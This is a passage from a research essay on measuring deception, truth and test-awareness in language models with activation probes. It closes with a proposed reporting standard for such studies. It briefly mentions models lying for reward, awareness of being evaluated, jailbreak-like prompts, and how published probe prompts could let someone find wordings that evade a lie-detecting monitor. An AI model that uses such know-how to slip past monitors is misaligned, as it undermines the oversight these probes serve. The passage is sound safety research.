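However, the definition is too permissive to help resolve conflicts. Klein's service probes responded to opinions of both the service and the food, so they are valid measures of both under this definition. A defender could reasonably treat bias as separate from validity, but a comparison of two restaurants using these probes would still be wrong.

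A harder problem is that the attribute may not exist as a single state. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often play discovered attacks without any component that represents them, because its search through possible moves produces each attack separately. A model's deceptions could likewise have no internal state in common. Two probes fitted on different deceptions might then work well on their own data and disagree on all other data, because there would be no general state of deception for either to measure. This possibility is compatible with Borsboom and colleagues' definition, which covers what must be true for a test to be valid but not how to find out whether it is true.

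### Letting each reading stand for its own context

Both readings may be right. In the 1948 survey, 37% and 73% were both accurate measures of what Americans said, each for a different question order. A model's state may depend on context in the same way.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity, although strong evidence or jailbreak-like prompts could do it. Gemini dropped the identity more easily when the instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen", and in the MASK scenarios, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt really did change what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a probe that read "Qwen" under that prompt and "Gemini" elsewhere would be correct both times.

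Taken too far, this approach means no reading can be wrong, because someone can call any probe score the truth about that prompt. A reading needs independent evidence from the context in which the researcher took it, and the model's behaviour is the obvious source.

Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They had their models play historical characters and assert those characters' false beliefs, then challenged each claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models stood by statements with higher truth scores more often, about 7% of the time for scores one standard deviation below average and 27% for scores one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. The score was therefore somewhat informative about how the model would behave while playing the character, but far too weak to predict individual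 replies.

### Whose belief makes a statement a lie?

A further difficulty with lie detectors is that it can be unclear who the speaker is. A lie is commonly defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but when a model plays a flat-earther, the speaker could be the character or the assistant that the model normally presents.

| Reply while playing a flat-earther | If the assistant's belief counts | If the character's belief counts |
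|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is flat" | Lie | Honest |
| "The Earth is a globe" | Honest | Lie |

Changing the definition flips every label, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.328 when both answers followed the character's prompt. If the labels are based on the character's belief instead, the same probe scores give an AUROC of 0.672. More data of this kind would not show which figure is right.

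Most datasets measure lies against what the model believes as the assistant. In Liars' Bench, which Goyal and colleagues used, a reply counts as a lie if the model has instructions to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues ask each question five times with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and keep it only if the answers agree with the facts. They measure lies against this default belief for the sake of safety, since users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

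That is a good reason to flag the reply, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. As Smith and colleagues argue, an actor who says false things on stage expects the audience to know the play is fiction. If a prompt can change a model's beliefs, as it seems to have done with Gemini, a different answer in another context doesn't prove the model is lying in this one.

A researcher could try to avoid the issue by detecting any statement the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Role-play is hard to classify under this definition too. The researcher could count a model that knowingly plays a part as saying something false even when its character tells the truth, or could treat fiction as neither true nor false. The researcher has to choose a definition before collecting the labels, because the definition determines what a correct detector would do.

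### Is the concept too unclear to measure?

When reasonable definitions give opposite labels, we might conclude that neither finding is valid. Some sceptics go further and deny that language models have beliefs at all, arguing that they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas. A model might also track the truth because doing so improves its predictions.

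Smith and colleagues raise a more moderate doubt. They say a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict its behaviour. But several attributions may predict equally well. If someone arrives at work without a keycard and says it is at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface.

This problem is worse for language models than for animals or people. If a dog goes to the kitchen, we can infer that it expects food there, because we know it wants food. With a model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two could explain the same reply. In a plain conversation, the model also only produces text, so we can't check whether its actions contradict its statements. An agent that runs code or places orders gives us more evidence.

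Unclear definitions are common in AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

Most concepts have some unclear cases, but researchers can still study the clear ones, so calling a concept unclear is too easy a way to dismiss an unwelcome result. A model that states a false capital city to win a reward, after giving the right one in its private reasoning, is a much better example of lying than a flat-earther. Bean and colleagues also recommend dividing a broad concept and measuring its parts separately. For instance, awareness of a public leaderboard and awareness of a live safety review could each get its own score. Giving up on a concept makes sense only when its plausible definitions disagree about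 the cases in dispute.

### A procedure for resolving a conflict

The five answers conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different claims. A readout must at least meet Borsboom's causal condition to count as measuring anything. Beyond that, a claim about a monitor depends mostly on the conditions in which the monitor is used, and a claim about which model has more of a property depends on what holds across prompts. A claim about the model's state at one moment can be specific to a context if evidence from that context supports it.

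A researcher facing two conflicting findings could work through the following steps.

1. Fix the claim. State which models and contexts it covers, whose belief counts, and which result would refute it. Some conflicts end here because the two findings support different claims.
2. Rule out differences in the pipeline. Run both sets of prompts through both pipelines, which gives four results. If the disagreement follows the pipeline, it says nothing about the prompts or the model. The layer alone can be enough. In Llama 3.3 70B, Sturgeon and colleagues found that a truth probe fitted on bare text reached an AUROC of 0.92 on chat-formatted statements at layer 56, but was at chance in layers 24 to 30.
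3. Test the nuisances. Change the suspected nuisance while holding the concept fixed, then do the opposite. Set aside a finding if its score mainly follows the nuisance.
4. Check the anchors. Score cases that should stay the same under both collections. If they move together, suspect the readout. If they hold still while the disputed cases move, a change in the model's state becomes more likely, though not certain.
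5. Intervene. Change the state and see whether behaviour changes as the concept predicts. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.
6. Restrict or withdraw the claim. If both findings survive, report each with its conditions. If the result depends on choices that nobody can justify, withdraw the claim that goes beyond them.

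The order matters because the later tests are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. For example, steering with a direction that tracks prompt format would mostly show how format affects the output. Step 5 is also limited because, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, a model's behaviour depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one may both do better with true beliefs, yet give opposite answers.

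### The opposite scaling trends

Chaudhary and colleagues report that awareness of being tested rises with model size, while Manek reports irregular and falling trends. Because the two studies tested different models, the results hardly conflict as descriptions of their own data, but they do conflict if either is treated as a claim about language models in general.

Two score files appear to have their layers and items swapped, which already complicates the pipeline check. Noël could reproduce the published figure from the files as they stand, but not after correcting the apparent swap. Nobody can tell whether the trend in that figure is positive or negative until the researchers confirm which arrangement they intended.

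If the files are correct, the question under the nuisance test is whether the scores measure the same thing in small and large models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used integrated gradients, which divides a model's output into contributions from each input token. In smaller models such as Phi-3-Mini, about 70% of the evaluation signal came from 5% of the tokens, mainly multiple-choice option markers and other formatting. In the larger Phi-3-Medium, the signal was spread more widely over the prompt.

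If this pattern holds in other families, a small model's score may reflect the prompt's format while a large model's score reflects what the prompt is about. A trend line through those scores would then combine measurements of two different things. The scoring items make this worse because the class of nearly every item can be identified from its format.

Anchors would have to be prompts that models of every size should recognise as tests equally well. Explicit announcements of a test seem good candidates, except that larger models understand them better. As with Kearns's benchmark factors, it is hard to find any aspect of a model's performance that doesn't change with size. Also, neither trend is based on an intervention in each model.

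The general claim should therefore be replaced with a narrower one: with the published prompts and items, scores tended to rise with size across the models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested. Under Noël's 36 pairs of framings, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored highest 11 times and the largest 14 times, which is no basis for ranking them. Awareness itself may well grow with size, but we can't tell from these scores.

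### The truth probe that inverts

The pipeline is less of a problem for the probe of Lampinen and colleagues, because the conversation about chakras changes only the text before the token, while the model, direction, layer and token stay the same.

This probe can't serve as a general monitor for false statements, because after the conversation it tended to rank false answers about chakras above true ones. To an operator who wants to stop false medical advice, it doesn't matter whether the model changed its mind or was playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues similarly warn that a conversation can score as "factual" on the probe and still be unreliable.

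The nuisance tests are incomplete. Refitting the direction with opposite-day examples dealt with one way in which truth and expected behaviour differ. But in the chakras conversation, the false answers are probably also more likely than the true ones and consistent with the character's beliefs and earlier replies. Running von Klinski's three tests on this probe would show whether it responds to likelihood, the character's belief or compliance.

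The anchors give a clearer result. Scores for the generic anchor questions stayed steady, so the readout did not break down completely. But none of the anchors were about chakras, so the readout could still have failed on that topic alone.

The model's behaviour could help distinguish role-play from a deeper change. A researcher could challenge its claims about chakras, tell it to stop role-playing, and ask it to help someone with diabetes choose a treatment. Results from Sturgeon and colleagues give a rough scale. Llama models fine-tuned to play a historical character stood by the character's false beliefs 14% of the time and reasoned consistently from them 35% of the time. The Llama model that became broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice stood by false statements 56% of the time and reasoned consistently from them 82% of the time. A model that dropped the chakra claims at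 the first challenge would look more like the models trained to play a character.

So far, the probe supports a claim only about generic facts, in short prompts and in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested. It is not yet known whether the activations still contain the medical facts after the chakras conversation, but a newly fitted probe could answer that. There may be no answer to whether the model believes its claims about chakras. If it defended them when challenged but told the person with diabetes to take insulin, neither "it believes them" nor "it doesn't believe them" would fit both replies. A researcher could still report that the model defends the claims but doesn't act on them.

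## What should a report say about how activations were collected?

A researcher has to repeat two collections of activations to find out why they disagree, but published papers often leave out details needed to repeat them. Noël rebuilt a published pipeline in several ways and found that choices missing from its description affected the score far more than the choice of model did. Other fields have had similar problems and written rules about what a paper must disclose.

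### Rules in other fields

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires survey researchers to publish the exact wording behind every reported result, the instructions to respondents and interviewers, and any earlier context, including question order, that "might reasonably be expected to influence responses". They must publish all this with the results, where readers can easily find it. They have 30 days to provide some other materials after someone requests them.

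The code also requires researchers to say if they skipped certain steps, such as weighting poll data or checking its quality. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the researchers skipped a step or forgot to mention it.

AAPOR's rule about context would be too weak for activations, because it covers only what researchers expect to matter. Few people would have expected a line-break character to reverse one of Noël's results. Probe researchers should therefore publish the complete input.

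In neuroimaging, a committee called COBIDAS wrote the best-known rules. *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2016) lists more than 100 items to report and marks many as mandatory. The items include the instructions for each condition, ideally as exact text, the version and revision number of all software, and a complete description of the baseline, including whether the screen was blank or showed a cross. The deployment framing in a probe study is a kind of baseline, and changing only that framing reversed Noël's trends.

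Nichols and colleagues recommend particular statistical methods, because some common mistakes are easy to identify, but they don't prescribe an experimental design, because studies vary too much. The same approach would suit probes. No one can say which prompt is right for announcing a test, but reporting the best of 30 layers without a control is clearly bad practice.

In "Datasheets for Datasets" (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting machine learning data with datasheets like those that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Stating the suitable uses is important for probes because someone could fit a lie detector on a published set of true and false statements and then run it on customer chats.

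### Do reporting rules change practice?

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist for animal research. For about half of 1,689 manuscripts, chosen at random, the journal *PLOS ONE* asked authors to state the page on which they had reported each item. Trained reviewers then assessed the accepted papers without knowing which group they came from. No paper in either group met all the requirements. Only one of the 38 items improved: the share of papers that properly described how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%.

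Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and authors who ignored two requests could still proceed to the next stage. *Nature* was stricter and sent a paper to reviewers only after its authors had submitted a checklist. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no such requirement. Between 2013 and 2015, reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample-size calculations improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*.

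This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Han and colleagues examined only 20 papers per journal in each year, and the journals may have differed in other ways. A paper also received partial credit for saying that its authors had not randomised, so better reporting does not necessarily mean better experiments.

Reporting seems to have large gaps when guidelines are not enforced. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* assessed 100 papers from 2010 and 2011 against 83 items adapted from an earlier neuroimaging checklist, *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008). The median paper reported 51% of the items. In survey research, *Are We Becoming More Transparent?* (Stefkovics, Eichhorst and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 899 articles from leading journals and found only small changes in reporting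 between 2011 and 2021, apart from a sharp fall in the reporting of response rates. Most academic journals do not adopt or enforce the survey standards.

AAPOR checks the organisations that join its Transparency Initiative every two years. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* (2022), most of those reviewed in 2019 passed without comments and only two needed major revisions. These organisations volunteered, so they were probably already more open than average.

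Overall, the evidence favours a short list of details to report, which somebody then checks. Checking should be easier for probe studies than for animal research. A reviewer can't tell from a manuscript how a laboratory really kept its mice, but can run a published prompt through an open model and see whether the score matches the reported one.

### A proposed standard

The standard below is a proposal, and no journal or professional body has adopted it. It has three levels, depending on what a study claims:

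- Level 1: information about a concept is decodable from the activations.
- Level 2: one model has more of a property than another.
- Level 3: a monitor is reliable enough to use.

Each item in the table applies at the level shown and at all higher levels. Researchers should answer every item that applies, even if the answer is "none" or "not tested".

| Item | Reason | From level |
|---|---|---|
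| Every prompt and system prompt, word for word | Rewording one framing can reverse a trend | 1 |
| Chat template, or a statement that there was none | The same model can score differently under different templates | 1 |
| Source of the responses and labels | Models may process their own text differently from other text, and the definition of a lie can flip the labels | 1 |
| Tokens read, and any averaging over them | Reading a different token can change a probe's AUROC considerably | 1 |
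| Layers read, and the rule for choosing among them | The best of many layers can look good by chance | 1 |
| Truncation, line breaks, start markers and blank tokens | These can change the result without changing the visible text | 1 |
| Model revision and numerical precision | Developers can change a model's files without changing its name | 1 |
| Method of choosing the prompts, and the number tried | A prompt chosen for its high score will usually do worse on new data | 1 |
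| Control scores, with the number of repeats and their spread | A useless direction can score well above 0.5 | 1 |
| Released files: prompts, code, and scores with labelled rows and columns | Other researchers can check the result and find mistakes | 1 |
| Score for every prompt tried | An average hides disagreement between prompts | 2 |
| Nuisances tested, and known ones left untested | A perfect AUROC does not show that the score ignores them | 2 |
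| Conditions of intended use | Results on short statements may not hold in long conversations | 3 |

Noël recommends reporting control scores, the scores for every prompt and the details of processing. Labelling rows and columns would have prevented the confusion over two released score files in which layers and items appear to be swapped.

Releasing the token numbers would specify the prompts' wording, template, line breaks and truncation. Before a model runs, software converts the text into a list of numbers, one for each token, and the model receives this list instead of the text. Two researchers who use the same list therefore give the model the same input, even if their software has different defaults. They would still need to know which model revision to run and which activations to read. The report should also include the prompts as ordinary text, so that people can judge whether they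 make sense.

### How many prompts, and which tests?

| Level | Prompts | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information is decodable | One set, if the claim covers only that set | New items, shuffled labels, and a classifier that sees only the wording |
| 2. One model has more of a property | At least ten framings of each kind, in every combination | Level 1 tests for each model, edits that change only a nuisance, anchor items, and a rebuilt pipeline |
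| 3. A monitor is reliable | Every system prompt in use, or a random sample of at least 60 | Errors at the actual threshold, nuisance edits, long conversations, and attempts to evade the monitor |

At Level 1, one set of prompts is enough because a single successful readout can establish the claim. The wording classifier tests whether the label could be predicted from the words alone. When researchers repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, they should also choose the layer again.

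The minimum of ten framings at Level 2 is based on Noël's lower estimates. It is only a starting point, because the estimates concern a single concept and some were much higher. Researchers should calculate the generalizability coefficient from their own data. If it is below 0.80, they can add framings or publish the scores without ranking the models. For a truth probe, which has no evaluation and deployment framings, they could place the same statements in ten or more templates.

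Testing every combination takes less computation than it seems to. With difference-of-means directions, ten framings of each kind require only 20 sets of activations, and subtracting the averages for each pair of framings, one of each kind, gives 100 directions. A logistic probe would need a separate fit for each pair, but no more activations.

Klein recommends naming plausible nuisances and, where possible, testing each with edits that leave the concept unchanged. Klein adds that passing these tests is necessary but does not prove that a probe measures the concept.

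A colleague can test the report by rebuilding the pipeline from only the published description and files, then trying to reproduce the scores. Similarly, Nichols and colleagues suggest that authors ask themselves whether the paper and its supplement would be enough for a colleague to prepare the same stimuli and analyse the data in a similar way.

At Level 3, the number of prompts in the fitting set matters less than the range of settings in which the operator tests the finished monitor. An operator with five system prompts can test all of them. If thousands of customers write their own, the operator needs a random sample. Suppose the monitor fails under a share p of these system prompts. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts reveal no failure is

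(1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor fails with 5% of system prompts, the probability that it works with all 60 in a random sample is about 0.046. An operator whose monitor works with all 60 can therefore be about 95% confident that it fails with fewer than 5% of system prompts. Thousands of conversations that share three system prompts could not support this conclusion.

The operator has to define failure before the test, for example as missing more than 10% of lies or flagging more than 1% of honest replies. By the same formula, showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest replies with no false alarms. Doing this for each of 60 system prompts would take 18,000 replies. An operator who can't collect that many could test fewer replies per prompt and make a weaker claim.

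A random sample of ordinary conversations reveals little about people who are trying to avoid detection, so testers should also try to evade the monitor. The operator should repeat the main tests whenever the model, system prompt or chat template changes.

### A completed example

The table below applies the standard to Poulis and colleagues' study of truth directions, using its text and appendices. They published it without such a standard in mind, and their description is more complete than many.

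| Item | Stated | Left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Five templates and four control versions in full, with a description of all nine sets of statements | Whether an arrow printed after the question stands for a line break |
| System prompt and chat template | Nothing | Whether the models received bare text or a chat format |
| Responses and labels | The models only read statements, and each label is the statement's known truth value | Nothing |
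| Tokens | The last token, without averaging | Nothing |
| Layers | Probes at every layer; the main comparison between tasks uses layer 25, with other depths in an appendix | Why the main comparison uses layer 25 |
| Processing | The software library, TransformerLens | Library version, start marker, line breaks and truncation |
| Model | Names and sizes of four models | Revision and numerical precision |
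| Choice of prompts | The two main templates were meant to give a clear contrast | Where the wordings came from, and whether others were tried |
| Controls | Random words before the statement, and a different last token | Scores with shuffled labels, random seeds, and variation between repeated fits |
| Files | Public code and datasets | Which version of the code produced the results |
| Scores for every prompt | Graphs for all five templates at every layer | Most of the exact values |
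| Nuisances | Tests with negation; statement length named as a possible problem | How well the wording alone predicts the labels |
| Intended use | No claim about use as a monitor | Nothing |

The answers to several of these questions may be in the public code, but readers should not have to search it for basic facts such as the chat template.

The most important omission is probably whether the prompts used a chat template. People normally use instruction-trained models like these four in a chat format. The probes read a full stop or colon as the last token, which suggests that no closing chat markers followed it. The prompts were therefore probably bare text, but a reader can't be certain.

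Other missing details matter less for the main findings. For example, numerical precision was presumably the same for every template, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them. It could still slightly affect the layer at which a probe starts to work.

The missing shuffled-label control hardly matters where a probe reached an AUROC near 1 on several hundred new statements, because chance would almost never produce that. It matters more for scores such as 0.57 or 0.59, where readers need to know how much the scores vary. The appendix gives the number of statements for fitting and testing, but not whether statements about the same city could appear in both groups. If they could, some of the high scores might be partly due to the probe memorising cities.

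The study's central conclusion is that truth directions are less universal than earlier work suggested. A few clear failures are enough to show this, so ten templates aren't necessary. But the finding that the exact wording of the question makes little difference is itself a general claim, and it rests on only four wordings, one of them specific to arithmetic.

### Objections to the standard

Testing extra framings on small models takes little compute because no training is involved. Noël's main experiments, with ten small models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card, and two further model families took about another hour on a more powerful rented card. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters would take much more compute, and Level 3 also requires many labelled conversations. Researchers without these resources can still publish a Level 1 result.

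Length is less of a problem, because most of the information can go into an appendix or a file. Long guidelines can also be condensed. For example, JAACAP's *Key Variables Extracted from the Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing* reduces the COBIDAS items to a short table for a psychiatry journal and refers readers to the full document for scan details.

A more serious worry is that authors will fill in a form without changing their papers, and the trial by Hair and colleagues supports it. Journals could reduce this risk by checking a few items themselves, for example by running one prompt and comparing the score with the reported one. Software can check others. In Noël's project, a script takes every number in the paper from a results file and stops if the file does not record how the researcher averaged the activations. Noël added this check after making errors that it would have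 caught. But a script cannot detect an important nuisance that the researcher has overlooked.

Researchers could also choose prompts that make a result look robust. Someone who tried all of Noël's 36 pairs of framings could publish ten that show a trend in the same direction and leave out the rest. A less obvious method is to use ten slight rewordings of the same sentence, which would produce similar scores but be a weak test of robustness.

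The best way to avoid picking prompts that favor a result is to fix the rule for choosing them before seeing any scores. Researchers could register the full list in advance, collect wordings from earlier papers, or ask people outside the project to write them. Holding critics to the same rule would stop them from picking strange prompts to make a sound measurement look fragile.

The trends failed to meet Noël's first threshold for stability, and Noël then switched to a different measure and threshold, which they passed. The paper reports this change and no longer relies on the new threshold. Noël also withdrew a recommendation to leave out the first and last layers after a test on new framings gave no clear evidence that leaving them out helped.

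Disclosing the prompts used to fit a probe could also weaken a monitor in use. If the model's weights are public, someone with those prompts could rebuild the probe and search for wordings that lower its score. With a closed model, outsiders can't read the activations, so the prompts would probably help them less. If the prompts spread online, developers might also train later models on them, and those models' activations on the prompts might then no longer be typical.

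Operators therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some prompts private, but this shouldn't exempt them from the rest of the standard. AAPOR allows organisations to withhold a dataset they cannot release, provided they explain why. An operator could likewise explain why it is withholding the prompts and publish the number of prompts, the rule for choosing them, the test results and a second set of prompts written by the same rule. Outside evaluators could check the private set under a confidentiality agreement.

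The operator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short code computed from its contents. An altered file would produce a different code. If the operator later releases the prompts or shows them to an evaluator, anyone who has them can use the hash to check that they are the originals. This check can't show that the prompts were good, so someone outside the company still has to read them.
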